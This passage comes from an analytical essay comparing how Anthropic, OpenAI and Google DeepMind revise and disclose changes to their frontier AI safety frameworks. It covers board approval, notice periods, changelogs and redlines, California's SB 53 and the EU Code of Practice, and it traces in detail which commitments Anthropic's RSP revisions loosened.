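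Requiring board approval also helps by delaying changes, so a team cannot rewrite a rule as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's late evaluations are a small example, because the team running them had no authority to change the three-month limit. If the team could have changed "every 3 months" to "about every 3 months", it might have had nothing to report.

However, Anthropic replaced autonomy tests without first updating its policy, which shows how a company can avoid the delay of getting approval. The approval rule applies only to revisions of the policy, so whoever interprets the policy can also decide whether a change needs to go to the board.

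None of the clauses sets a minimum delay, and an approval rule need not slow a company much. Five versions of the RSP took effect in 2026, between 27 and 43 days apart.

Internal approval is a better check on individuals than on the company. Under the first two versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, neither a manager nor the chief executive could loosen the policy alone, but the board could. OpenAI's chief executive can loosen the Preparedness Framework alone, although the board can intervene afterwards. Google DeepMind has not published enough to show whether any one person could loosen its framework alone.

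### The powers side by side

The table shows who held each power over a revision, according to the main text of each framework. "None named" means the company did not assign the power in writing, though someone may have exercised it in practice.

| Framework | Proposes | Advises | Company must consult | Approves | Can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | None named | None named | Long-Term Benefit Trust; also governments, for an emergency loosening | Board | None named |
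| Anthropic, version 2.0 (2024) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None named | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board | None named |
| OpenAI, beta (2023) | Preparedness team or any other team | Safety Advisory Group | None named | Leadership | Board |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | None named, though the Safety Advisory Group may recommend updates | Safety Advisory Group | None named | Leadership | Board |
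| Google DeepMind, version 1.0 (2024) | None named | None named | None named | None named | None named |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (2026) | None named | Unclear: unnamed bodies "review" the new text | None named | Unclear: the same bodies may or may not have to consent | None named |

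## When and how the public had to be told

After approving a revision, a company can publish a draft for comment, publish the final text before the effective date, publish it on that date, or disclose the change afterwards. Anthropic has used three of these options in 2026, though not all of them for the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

### Four kinds of notice

None of the three companies promised to publish drafts for comment, which would have let outsiders object while the company could still change its plans. In version 1.0 of the RSP, Anthropic welcomed input from other groups working on AI risk, but those groups would have been commenting on rules already in force.

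The lack of a draft had a small but visible drawback in 2026. In version 3.1, released 37 days after version 3.0, Anthropic clarified two passages that readers had pointed out. It reworded one of them, the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, again in version 3.4 because of "further issues that have come up in discussion". Readers of a draft might have caught some of these problems before the text took effect.

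A company that publishes a final policy before it takes effect has usually made up its mind, but outsiders can study the new rules while the old ones still apply. Anthropic gave such notice for its usage policy, which sets rules for customers. According to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*, the company announced a ban, effective 12 November, on sustained cruelty towards its models. It published the new policy in October, so customers had at least two weeks to complain, adapt or leave.

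When a company publishes a change on the day it takes effect, outsiders learn which text applies from then on. They can still criticise a change that loosens the framework, but the company may already be relying on it when they first read it.

When a company discloses a change only after making it, outsiders may judge the company by the old text in the meantime. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy on reporting breaches of the RSP and released the new text to staff. It posted the text publicly on 24 March, at least 24 days later. The revision gave employees more ways to raise concerns, so the delay probably did no harm. If it had removed some, outsiders would have believed for several weeks that employees still had them.

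Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on how the RSP had changed since the previous risk report, including changes to two thresholds. Anthropic had already published those changes, but the section helps readers who don't follow every version.

### Anthropic's three wordings

Anthropic has promised notice of changes to the RSP since the first version, in three different forms.

| Version of the RSP | When the new text must be public |
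|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | "before they are implemented", where "they" are the updates |
| 2.0 (2024) | "before any changes take effect" |
| 3.0 and 3.4 (2026) | "prior to or on its effective date" |

Anthropic may have meant the same thing by the wording in versions 1.0 and 2.0, but the two can give different deadlines. Suppose a revision lets the company wait longer between evaluations from 1 May, and the company first uses the extra time on 1 June. One could argue that it does not implement the change until June, so version 1.0 would have allowed it to publish the revision as late as 31 May. On that reading, version 2.0 tightened the promise by requiring Anthropic to publish the revision before it took effect on 1 May.

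The third wording was in place by version 3.0, which probably introduced it. Anthropic said version 2.2 amended a single footnote, and its account of version 2.1 covers only capability thresholds and when to reconsider them. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite that replaced most of the old policy.

Anthropic's changelog does not mention the new wording, although the old clause required the company to log every difference. The two-sentence entry for version 3.0 calls it "a comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to an announcement for a summary. Anthropic's public page also did not list a redline for version 3.0, at least up to July 2026, so readers had to compare the two clauses directly to find the change.

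Version 3.0 loosens the promise Anthropic made in version 2.0. Both versions permit publication a day or more before a revision takes effect, but only version 3.0 clearly permits publication at any time on the effective date. If a revision takes effect at midnight and Anthropic publishes it at noon that day, Anthropic breaks the promise in version 2.0 but keeps the one in version 3.0.

The loosening amounts to less than a day, however, and may have changed nothing in practice. Anthropic's public entries for versions 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 3.0 are dated the day each version took effect, so it seems to have been publishing on the effective date all along. Whether that satisfied the older wording depends on what time each version went online and what time it took effect, but the covers give only a date. A revision that applied from the moment of publication would have been a borderline case, and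 one that applied from midnight would have been late.

The new promise is also easier for an outsider to check, because doing so requires only two dates. Testing the old wording requires the time of publication and the time the change took effect, and Anthropic published neither.

### No minimum period

None of the three wordings sets a minimum notice period. Under version 2.0, Anthropic could have published a revision at 11:59 p.m. and applied it at midnight. The difference between "before" and "on" therefore matters much less than the difference between either and, for example, 30 days' notice.

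Version 1.0 let Anthropic limit its public explanation when loosening the policy in an emergency, but Anthropic still had to publish the new text before implementing it. Because the promise set no minimum notice period, it could cover emergencies without delaying changes for long.

Outsiders have disagreed about how much notice Anthropic gave of version 3.0, partly because notice can be measured against two different events. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on, but thanked the company for admitting "in advance" that it was not going to keep them. Anthropic announced the new text on the day it took effect, so it gave no advance notice of the text itself, but the announcement could still have come before any conduct that the old text would have forbidden, such as releasing a particular model. In a second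 post on the new policy, thezvi was less reassured, because Anthropic could change the contents at any time and readers had to rely on trust.

A minimum notice period would give employees time to raise objections with the board, customers time to ask what the change meant for them, and legislators time to question the company before it relied on the new rule. The company might also hesitate to propose loosening a rule if it had to defend the change for a month while the stricter rule still applied.

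A delay also holds up good changes. If a company discovers that a threshold is set too high to catch a dangerous model, a 30-day wait keeps that threshold in force for another month. The company could delay only revisions that loosen a commitment, but then someone must decide which revisions those are. Anthropic called the changes in version 3.1 "mostly clarificatory", even though one of them arguably loosened a threshold. Requiring the company to follow whichever text, old or new, is stricter on each point until the waiting period ends would avoid this problem. The company could still apply stricter safeguards immediately, as it always can.

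Anthropic's notice clause also covers only the RSP. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has put many of its concrete plans in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. It promised to report whether it met them and to keep past Roadmaps available, but the rule about effective dates does not apply to the Roadmap. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic completed a goal on testing its defences against misuse on 6 October 2026, almost three months before the target date. It announced this on 19 October, when it removed the goal from the Roadmap and explained why. Anthropic could also make a Roadmap goal less ambitious and announce the change afterwards, which it could not do with a clause of the RSP.

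### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its beta framework, OpenAI did not promise to tell the public about revisions, either before or after they took effect. It called the framework a living document and expected to update it often, but did not say when or how readers would learn of the changes. It did promise that the framework and the decisions made under it would be visible to the board and within the company. The beta label invited comments on that version but did not commit OpenAI to showing anyone a draft of the next one.

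Google DeepMind likewise promised periodic review in 2024 but did not promise to tell anyone about changes. A company can keep such a promise by reviewing its framework every year and changing it in private. Anthropic also called the RSP "a living document" in version 3.0, but a separate clause requires it to give notice of changes.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published their revised frameworks without having promised to, but a promise would also let readers interpret the absence of a new version. If Anthropic keeps its promise, someone who finds no new version on the RSP page can assume that the old rules still apply. Without a promise, the company may have changed its rules but not yet published the new version.

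Version 2 of OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the adjustment, among other conditions, but the framework sets no deadline for doing so. The framework does not require OpenAI to tell the public about ordinary revisions, such as a new definition of a risk category.

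The "last updated" date on version 2 doesn't help either, because it doesn't show whether OpenAI had begun to follow the new rules earlier.

In August 2026, before it had a new text to show, OpenAI disclosed that it was rewriting its framework. Outsiders could tell OpenAI what they wanted from the rewrite, but they could not compare the new rules with the old ones. The framework had not required this disclosure.

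Google DeepMind did not make publication one of the steps in the yearly review that it promised in version 3.1.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, has required public notice of some framework changes since 1 January 2026. It applies most heavily to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates. According to Mayer Brown (2025), such a developer must publish a frontier AI framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

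The law lets developers disclose a change up to 30 days after making it, so a developer can apply a looser rule for weeks before publishing it. On timing, the law therefore requires less than Anthropic had already promised. Versions 3.1 and 3.2 of the RSP took effect 27 days apart. If Anthropic had relied only on the 30-day limit, it could have replaced version 3.1 before having to publish it.

SB 53 requires more than Anthropic's notice clause in one respect, because the developer must justify the change. Anthropic promised to publish the new text and record the differences, which it could do without giving reasons. If a company doubles an evaluation interval, for example, SB 53 allows readers to assess its argument for doing so.

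The duty depends on the word "material", which the law does not define, as DLA Piper (2025) pointed out. The word presumably covers removing a threshold but not correcting a spelling mistake. Anthropic's move from publishing "before" a change takes effect to publishing "prior to or on" the effective date is harder to classify. It alters a public commitment, but only by hours, and a company could reasonably conclude that it did not have to justify the change. The developer is the first to decide whether a change is material, and outsiders cannot dispute that decision if they never see the change.

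### Whether SB 53 covers the RSP

Anthropic has a separate document for SB 53, its new Frontier Compliance Framework, which it presented as the framework the law requires. It outlined its compliance plan on 19 December 2025, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Two months later, in version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic explained that the RSP might serve some legal requirements but was not meant to cover them all, and that it would use separate documents where the law required something more or different. A footnote gives SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk as an example.

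If SB 53 applies only to the compliance framework, Anthropic can revise the RSP without having to justify the change to the public. Version 3.4 may be an example. Anthropic had promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have regular clearance, but now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and give the rest of those staff minimally redacted copies. Unless the compliance framework contains the same promise, this change does not modify that framework, materially or otherwise. Anthropic published and explained the change under its own policy.

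SB 53 arguably reaches further. A California State Assembly committee analysis described a frontier AI framework as a developer's "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risk. The RSP fits that description whatever Anthropic calls it. Anthropic's narrower idea of catastrophe doesn't exclude the RSP either, because SB 53 covers risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, and the disasters the RSP addresses are far above those figures. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would formalise practices it already followed, and pointed to the RSP.

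The narrower reading still seems more natural. A developer that has written and published a framework has met SB 53's requirement to do so, even if it also publishes other documents about the same risks. The wider reading would make every voluntary safety document of this kind legally binding, since developers must comply with their frameworks or face penalties. That could discourage companies from publishing more than the law requires. No public ruling seems to have settled the point.

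A revision of the RSP could still fall under SB 53 indirectly. If the compliance framework refers to the RSP for a threshold, changing that threshold in the RSP also changes what the compliance framework requires. If the compliance framework states its own threshold, the two thresholds can come to differ, and only a change to the one in the compliance framework counts under SB 53. A reader therefore has to check both documents to tell whether Anthropic had to justify a change.

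The arrangement also gives companies a reason to put their firmer promises in documents the law doesn't cover. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, has criticised Anthropic for being the first company to supplement its policy with a weaker compliance framework, which he said contained no binding provisions on the internal use of models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists this among several criticisms to which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use. But they can do so without binding themselves to specific limits, so Calvin could be right even if the framework complies with the law.

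A change to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework raises the same question, because OpenAI also has a separate Frontier Governance Framework for the legal requirements.

### The EU Code and New York's RAISE Act

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to keep a framework for severe risks and to assess it at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe its adequacy, or their adherence to it, has been materially undermined. The review clause in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework has much the same triggers, which suggests that the company wrote it with the Code in mind.

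For every update, signatories must include a changelog that describes how and why the framework has changed, with a version number and a date. This is more demanding than SB 53, which covers only material updates. Signatories must give the European Commission's AI Office access to an updated framework within five business days of confirming it. But they have to publish only a summary, and only so far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the public may never see the changelog.

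To compare the deadlines, suppose a company confirmed a material revision on Monday 1 June 2026 and it took effect the same day.

| Rule | Who must receive the new text | Latest time | Must the company give reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0 | The public | Before the company implements the change | Only for an emergency loosening, as far as possible |
| RSP 2.0 | The public | Before the change takes effect on 1 June | No |
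| RSP 3.0 and 3.4 | The public | The end of 1 June | No |
| EU Code | The AI Office | 8 June | Yes |
| SB 53 | The public | 1 July | Yes |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet governed any revision. The state amended it in 2026 to follow California's law much more closely, and it appears to treat material modifications the same way, requiring companies to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. If so, a second state would be able to enforce the duty, but the public would not get earlier notice. New York would also have the same difficulty as California with companies that keep one framework for the law and another for their own commitments.

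## Version numbers, changelogs and redlines

After a company announces a revision, readers still have to find out what changed. Suppose its framework said "We will publish our test results" and now says "We will aim to publish our test results". The two added words remove the duty to publish, because a company that tries and fails has still kept its promise.

If the version number goes from 1.0 to 1.1, readers know only that something changed. A changelog lists what its author considered notable, which might be "minor edits on transparency". A redline marks every edit, including the words "aim to" and even the commas. If version 1.0 is still online, readers can compare the two texts themselves, even without a changelog or redline.

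### What each record leaves out

Companies choose their own version numbers, and the number may rise only slightly when the policy changes a lot. Anthropic described the updates in version 2.1 of the RSP as minor, but in that version it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before it had a model at the level below.

A changelog saves readers time and can give reasons for changes, but its author decides what goes in. Anthropic promised in version 2.0 to log "any differences from the prior draft". Its list for that version has eleven headed entries, introduced as "the most notable changes". Some selection makes sense, because a complete list would be nearly as long as a redline. But readers can't tell from the list whether an unlisted clause stayed the same or changed in a way Anthropic thought unimportant.

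Some entries are also much more useful than others. For version 3.3, Anthropic wrote that it had refined its approach to "off-cycle updates regarding the risks of individual models". Readers can't tell from this what the old rule was, what the new one is or which is stricter. Six weeks later, in the changelog for version 3.4, Anthropic gave both the old and the new rule on which staff see unredacted Risk Reports, so readers can tell from the entry alone that the duty has become narrower. Anthropic explained that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

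Software usually makes a redline by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, then marking everything else as deleted or inserted. This shows every edit but gives them all the same weight. Between versions 3.1 and 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic replaced the letter x in figures such as "4x" with a multiplication sign. A redline would mark each of those replacements in the same way as a new capability threshold. It would not include the reasons for the changes, or any changes to documents outside the policy, such as the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

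### Redlines after a rewrite

A redline works best when most of the old text survives. In version 2.2, Anthropic amended one footnote, so a redline takes readers almost straight to the change. Version 3.0 replaced most of the policy, so a redline would show many pages of deleted and new text, but not which new clause, if any, replaced each old one.

Many comparison programs also show a moved passage as a deletion in one place and an insertion in another, so readers have to match the two themselves. In a safety framework, moving a passage can change its force. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Suppose an old policy required certain defences against hackers, and a rewrite lists the same defences, word for word, among the recommendations. Anthropic would no longer be committed to them, but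 someone who used a redline only to check whether the words were still there would miss the change.

After a company rewrites its framework, a table would be more helpful, showing each old commitment beside the clause that replaced it, or beside a blank if nothing did. Anthropic instead referred readers to its announcement of version 3.0, where it offered to discuss "some of the thinking behind the changes".

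Outsiders have supplied some of the missing comparison. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by analysts at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, explains how the new policy works and what changed. The analysts thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. They also worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A redline would not contain these judgments, but readers still need the old text to check them.

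### What the three companies keep

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included an appendix for version history. The changelog in the latest text has an entry for every version. The company also describes revisions on its website, usually more briefly.

At the start of July 2026, a week before version 3.4 took effect, Anthropic's website offered redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. The missing redline for 3.0 matters least, because a redline of a complete rewrite is hard to use. The one for 2.1 is harder to excuse, because a redline is a good way to check a company's claim that its changes were minor. But readers can make their own redlines, because the same page lists every version back to 1.0.

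Anthropic has not promised to keep past versions of the RSP available. The RSP commits the company to recording "the differences" between versions and to keeping "the current version" on its website. Anthropic did promise to keep past versions of its Roadmap, which sets out non-binding goals, available.

OpenAI did not promise a changelog in its beta framework, but it included one in version 2, the first revision. It explained in a separate box why it had stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and had moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research.

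OpenAI called the twelve items in the changelog "key changes", which implies there were other changes. The last item, "Clarify the governance process", does not mention that OpenAI removed its statement that any team could propose a revision.

OpenAI announced version 2 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which only partly overlaps with the changelog. OpenAI disclosed in the changelog that it was giving less priority to safety drills, but left this out of the announcement. The announcement is plainer about the provision for rivals with weaker safeguards. OpenAI wrote there that "we may adjust our requirements", whereas in the changelog it listed the provision under the heading "Clarify our focus on marginal risk".

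OpenAI does not say in version 2 or the announcement where to find the beta. It also does not promise a changelog, a redline or an archive for later revisions. The company is now rewriting the framework, so readers may want to save a copy of version 2 to compare with the next text.

Google DeepMind took longer to describe its changes inside the framework. Version 3.0 had a section called "Past Updates and Changes", but it only linked to versions 1.0 and 2.0. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) was the first to describe changes in that section. It lists six changes for version 3.1 and none for the earlier versions. Google DeepMind also lists all four versions on its website, so the old texts are easy to find.

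Even a short list of changes can help show which version an article describes. In September 2026, Rijo reported higher security levels and new tiers in Google DeepMind's framework. Google DeepMind had already listed these changes under version 3.1 in April, so Rijo's article probably describes that version, although its date might suggest a later one.

The list leaves out at least one edit that could matter. Google DeepMind wrote in version 3.0 that the framework "will be updated at least once a year", then changed "updated" to "reviewed" in version 3.1. Taken literally, this loosens the commitment, because a company can review a framework without updating it. But Google DeepMind also wrote in version 3.0 that it "may" update its thresholds and tests after an assessment, so it might have meant "reviewed" all along, which an entry in the list could have clarified.

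Announcements are a less reliable record than the frameworks, because companies can edit them later. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework in September 2025. The post now also has an "updated" date of 17 April 2026, the day the company published version 3.1. Readers can tell from the two dates that the post changed, but not which sentences are original.

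| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of changes planned in the first framework | Version-history appendix | None promised to the public | None promised to the public |
| First list of changes in the framework's own record | Version 2.0, October 2024 | Version 2, April 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| Redlines | Versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, as of early July 2026 | None known | None known |
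| Old texts | All on the policy's web page | No directions to the beta in version 2 or its announcement | All listed on the website |
| Promise to list future changes | Yes | No | No |

### Two accounts of version 3.1 of the RSP

Anthropic described version 3.1 of the RSP twice, and the two accounts differ. On its website, it reported "two minor updates" that did not significantly change the substance. These were a clearer definition of the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and a reminder that Anthropic could still pause development. It also mentioned smaller edits for style and clarity.

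The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) lists three changes, including one to "how we use internal feedback on Risk Reports". Anthropic again called the changes "mostly clarificatory" and said they were not significant, but added that the new threshold definition "involves some substantive changes".

The accounts can be reconciled, since a change can have some substance without being significant, and Anthropic may have counted the edit on feedback among the smaller ones when it wrote the web page. Even so, someone who read only the web page would not have known to look for a change to the rules on feedback. Anthropic mentioned the change in the changelog but did not explain there whether it now had to do more with the feedback or less.

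The threshold shows why the web page should also have included the word "substantive". Anthropic explained there which kind of progress had to double, but did not mention that it had also changed the baseline. In version 3.0, the baseline was progress from 2018 to 2024. In version 3.1, it is the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D", which is an estimate of how fast progress would be now without much help from AI.

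The new baseline can make the threshold harder or easier to reach. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI capabilities improved by 10 points a year between 2018 and 2024, which puts the old threshold at 20 points a year. If companies now have more chips, progress without AI's help might be 14 points a year, which puts the new threshold at 28. A model that raises actual progress to 22 has then crossed the old threshold but not the new one. If instead the easy ideas have run out, progress without AI's help might be only 8 points a year, which puts the new threshold at 16. A model that raises actual progress to 17 has then crossed the new threshold but not the old one. Whether the revision loosens the policy in practice therefore depends on Anthropic's own estimate of progress without AI's help.

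Anthropic also published a redline of version 3.1, so readers did not have to rely on either account. But they had little reason to open the redline unless they suspected that "a clearer definition" might contain something more.

### Outside archives and trackers

Independent records are useful when a company's own account is incomplete or when the company takes down an old text. They also let readers check whether the company altered a version after publishing it.

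AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, lists each version of a framework as a separate document, with dates, a summary and a link to the official text. The format suits legislation better than company policy. The entry for version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, for example, gives 4 February 2025 as the date of both proposal and enactment.

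According to the summary in that entry, version 2.0 establishes Critical Capability Levels. This is a fair description of the document on its own, but Google DeepMind had introduced those levels in version 1.0. To learn what changed, a reader has to find both versions and compare them.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares companies' policies by topic. It is useful for checking whether an unusual clause in one framework is standard elsewhere, but it is a poor way to follow one framework over time because it is only as current as its last update. In June 2026, a copy at METR's old web address still listed version 2.2 of the RSP, more than three months after version 3.0 took effect. METR may have a newer copy on its current site, but a reader of the old one could have mistaken version 2.2 for the current policy.

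METR (2025) also drafted a model framework with a changelog section, and marked which passages came from the EU Code of Practice, California's SB 53 or neither. If companies marked their own frameworks this way, readers could see at once whether a revision changed a clause written to meet a legal requirement.

Automated trackers are faster. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, runs a tracker of changes to AI companies' policies. Another tracker, ConductAtlas, saves copies of policy pages and lists each copy with a time and a long string of letters and digits. Such a string is normally a fingerprint calculated from the page's contents, so changing even one character produces a different string. This lets a tracker detect very small edits without anyone reading the page, but the fingerprint does not show whether an edit matters.

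On 7 September 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) reported a change to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework when only the links to other articles around the text had changed. It reported that a reference to the Hugging Face incident had disappeared and that the framework now directed readers "to different safety and research documentation". ConductAtlas rated the change low in severity, but someone who read only the summary might have thought that OpenAI had removed the incident from its framework.

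A tracker can also miss a change. Companies often publish each version of a framework as a separate file, as Google DeepMind does, and a tracker that watches only the old file will report no change even after the company has published a replacement. A tracker that saves a page every two days can date an edit only to within two days, which is too imprecise to test a promise to publish on or before the effective date.

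Commentators can explain what a change means, which databases and trackers don't do well. In its list of changes for version 3.1, Google DeepMind said it had added a description of its internal governance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a Substack commentary, called the new section "thin" and criticised the framework for relying on internal judgment. But commentators choose which revisions to write about, and small ones get less attention than rewrites.

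### Four questions for any revision

The questions below apply to each changed clause separately, because a company may fully disclose one part of a revision and not mention another.

1. **Is the old text available?** The best evidence is a copy on the company's own site, with its version number and date. A copy in an outside archive will also do, though readers then have to trust the archive or find a second copy to check it against. Without the old text, nobody outside the company can answer the next two questions with confidence.

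2. **Does the company name the changed clause?** An entry should let readers find the clause and see what the company altered. "How we use internal feedback on Risk Reports" passes only in part, because it identifies the subject but not the change. A redline always identifies the change, but readers may have to pick it out from dozens of trivial ones.

3. **Does the company describe the change as a weakening and give a reason?** It need not use that word. The entry for version 3.4 is clear enough, because it sets "at least 200 Anthropic employees" against "all regular-clearance Anthropic staff". "Clarify" and "refine" are not, if the company may now do something that the old text forbade. The company may sincerely believe that it has only clarified the clause, so readers should compare the texts before accusing it of hiding a loosening. The question does not arise for a change that only tightens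 the rules.

4. **Could readers learn of the change before it took effect?** This depends on when the company published the new text, not on how well it explained the change. Anthropic dated its web entry for version 3.1 of the RSP 2 April 2026, the day the version took effect, so the most careful reader of the redline had at best a few hours' warning.

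## What Anthropic's revisions loosened and how they were disclosed

Anthropic loosened its commitments in at least five of its eight revisions of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Most of these changes appear in the policy's changelog or in the short entries on Anthropic's web page. Some appear only in the changelog, and a few appear in neither.

### Version 2.0: what the changelog covered

In October 2024, Anthropic most clearly loosened its rules for models that could act on their own. Under version 1.0, a model reached ASL-3 if it passed half of a set of autonomy tasks, and Anthropic had to have ASL-3 security in place before training it further. In version 2.0, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which a model reached once it could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint led to more tests, but Anthropic would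 only "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 security standard by then.

The changelog entry is good because Anthropic named the old threshold, described its replacement and explained that it no longer thought abilities at that level called for ASL-3. Anthropic also added a threshold for AI that can automate or greatly speed up AI research.

One LessWrong commenter asked why Anthropic had replaced a model's ability to copy itself with the ability to do AI research as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The commenter argued that the first ability was already concerning, while the second might be catastrophic. If that is right, the change let Anthropic wait longer before upgrading its safeguards. The changelog was clear, so the commenter and Anthropic agreed on what had changed, though they disagreed about the danger.

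Anthropic also openly dropped its prescribed tests and the sixfold safety buffer. It promised to replace the buffer only with informal forecasts of how much its models might improve before the next round of tests. It explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to set the buffer's size precisely. That uncertainty is a reason to doubt the number six, but it could also justify a larger buffer.

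Some entries have headings that understate the changes they describe. Under "Clarified ASL-3 and ASL-2 security threat models", Anthropic disclosed that it had removed a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which someone trains another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities. Another change appears under a heading that begins "Clarified requirements for deployments with trusted users". Version 1.0 had required every way of offering an ASL-3 model to pass intensive red-teaming, but version 2.0 let Anthropic rely on access controls and monitoring for its own staff and for customers it trusted enough.

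In the same entry, Anthropic said it would "still require passing intensive red-teaming" for systems open to the general public. It kept that requirement but changed the standard for passing. In version 1.0, Anthropic summarised its promise as not deploying an ASL-3 model until thorough red-teaming found "no risk of catastrophe". Version 2.0 required a demonstration that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous help, and Anthropic explained in a footnote that it had not set a number of hours or pass-fail criteria. The new standard is more realistic, since no amount of testing can show that a risk is zero, but it is also lower. The only hint of this in the changelog is a general entry about making the safeguards "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused".

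### Two changes missing from the changelog

Anthropic left out a loosened commitment that caused an argument seven months later. In version 1.0, it had promised to "define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models", and had made the same promise for every higher level.

In version 2.0, Anthropic promised instead to add the capability thresholds for ASL-4 to the policy and to check any ASL-3 model against them before deploying it. This moved the deadline from training to deployment. Anthropic also now had to give readers only a description of the dangerous abilities, not the tests that would detect them, and it no longer promised anything about ASL-5. The earlier deadline mattered because a model can do harm before its release if someone steals its weights or it escapes during internal use. None of the changelog's eleven entries mentions the change.

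The other omission concerns rival companies. In a footnote to version 1.0, Anthropic said it would judge its models' risks against a baseline that excluded other companies' language models. Otherwise, each company could use the others' dangerous models to excuse its own, which Anthropic called a "race to the bottom". Version 2.0 kept a similar baseline for its weapons threshold. But a footnote in that version allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones, on the grounds that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

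Anthropic had rejected very similar reasoning a year earlier. The footnote widened the grounds for an exception, and the changelog did not mention this. Version 1.0 already had an emergency clause, but the example in that clause was much more extreme. Anthropic would still have had to revise the policy before lowering a safeguard, so the footnote arguably loosened nothing by itself.

Outside readers seem to have missed the change to the ASL-4 promise too. Those who compared the texts in October 2024 argued mostly about the evaluation interval, the autonomy tests and how much discretion Anthropic had gained. When critics discussed the ASL-4 promise in May 2025, they dated its removal to March 2025.

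### Version 2.1: one sentence too few

On 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped the promise openly, at least in the changelog, which said it had "decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations" by the time it developed ASL-N models (for example, ASL-4 evaluations for an ASL-3 model). Anthropic seems to have regarded the promise as still in force until then, although version 2.0 had already replaced it with something weaker.

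Anthropic's reason was that capability thresholds do not naturally come in levels. Version 2.0 had already recognised that one dangerous ability might require better security but not tighter deployment controls, so "the next level" could mean different things for different dangers. Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

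Version 2.1 loosened the commitment to have the next tests ready in time, although the new promise is broader in that it covers every threshold. The old wording required Anthropic to produce a set of tests by a deadline. Under the new wording, Anthropic could reconsider the list, decide to leave it unchanged and still have done everything it promised.

The revision also added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop CBRN weapons, and it split the threshold for AI research into two.

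On its web page, Anthropic described these additions and repeated word for word the changelog's sentence about reconsidering the thresholds. The web entry ends there, omitting the changelog's next sentence, which is about dropping the old promise. Anyone who relied on the web page would have learned about the new commitment without learning that Anthropic had dropped an earlier one.

At least two copies of the full version 2.1 document exist, and the changelog is easier to find in one than in the other. Anthropic listed it in the table of contents of the first copy but not the second, which also has different numbers on some pages. It isn't clear why the copies differ.

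### The dispute over Claude Opus 4

The omission became controversial 52 days later, on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first Claude model with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them but could no longer rule it out, and called the step precautionary and provisional. Under version 1.0, Anthropic should have defined the ASL-4 evaluations before training such a model.

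The same day, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete, reported that Anthropic's latest policy did not publicly define ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the safety levels worked, and to the descriptions of past versions on Anthropic's website.

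This reply was partly right, because the promise did change in October 2024. But it referred the reporter to a revision whose changelog omitted that change, and to a website that did not mention the removal in March either.

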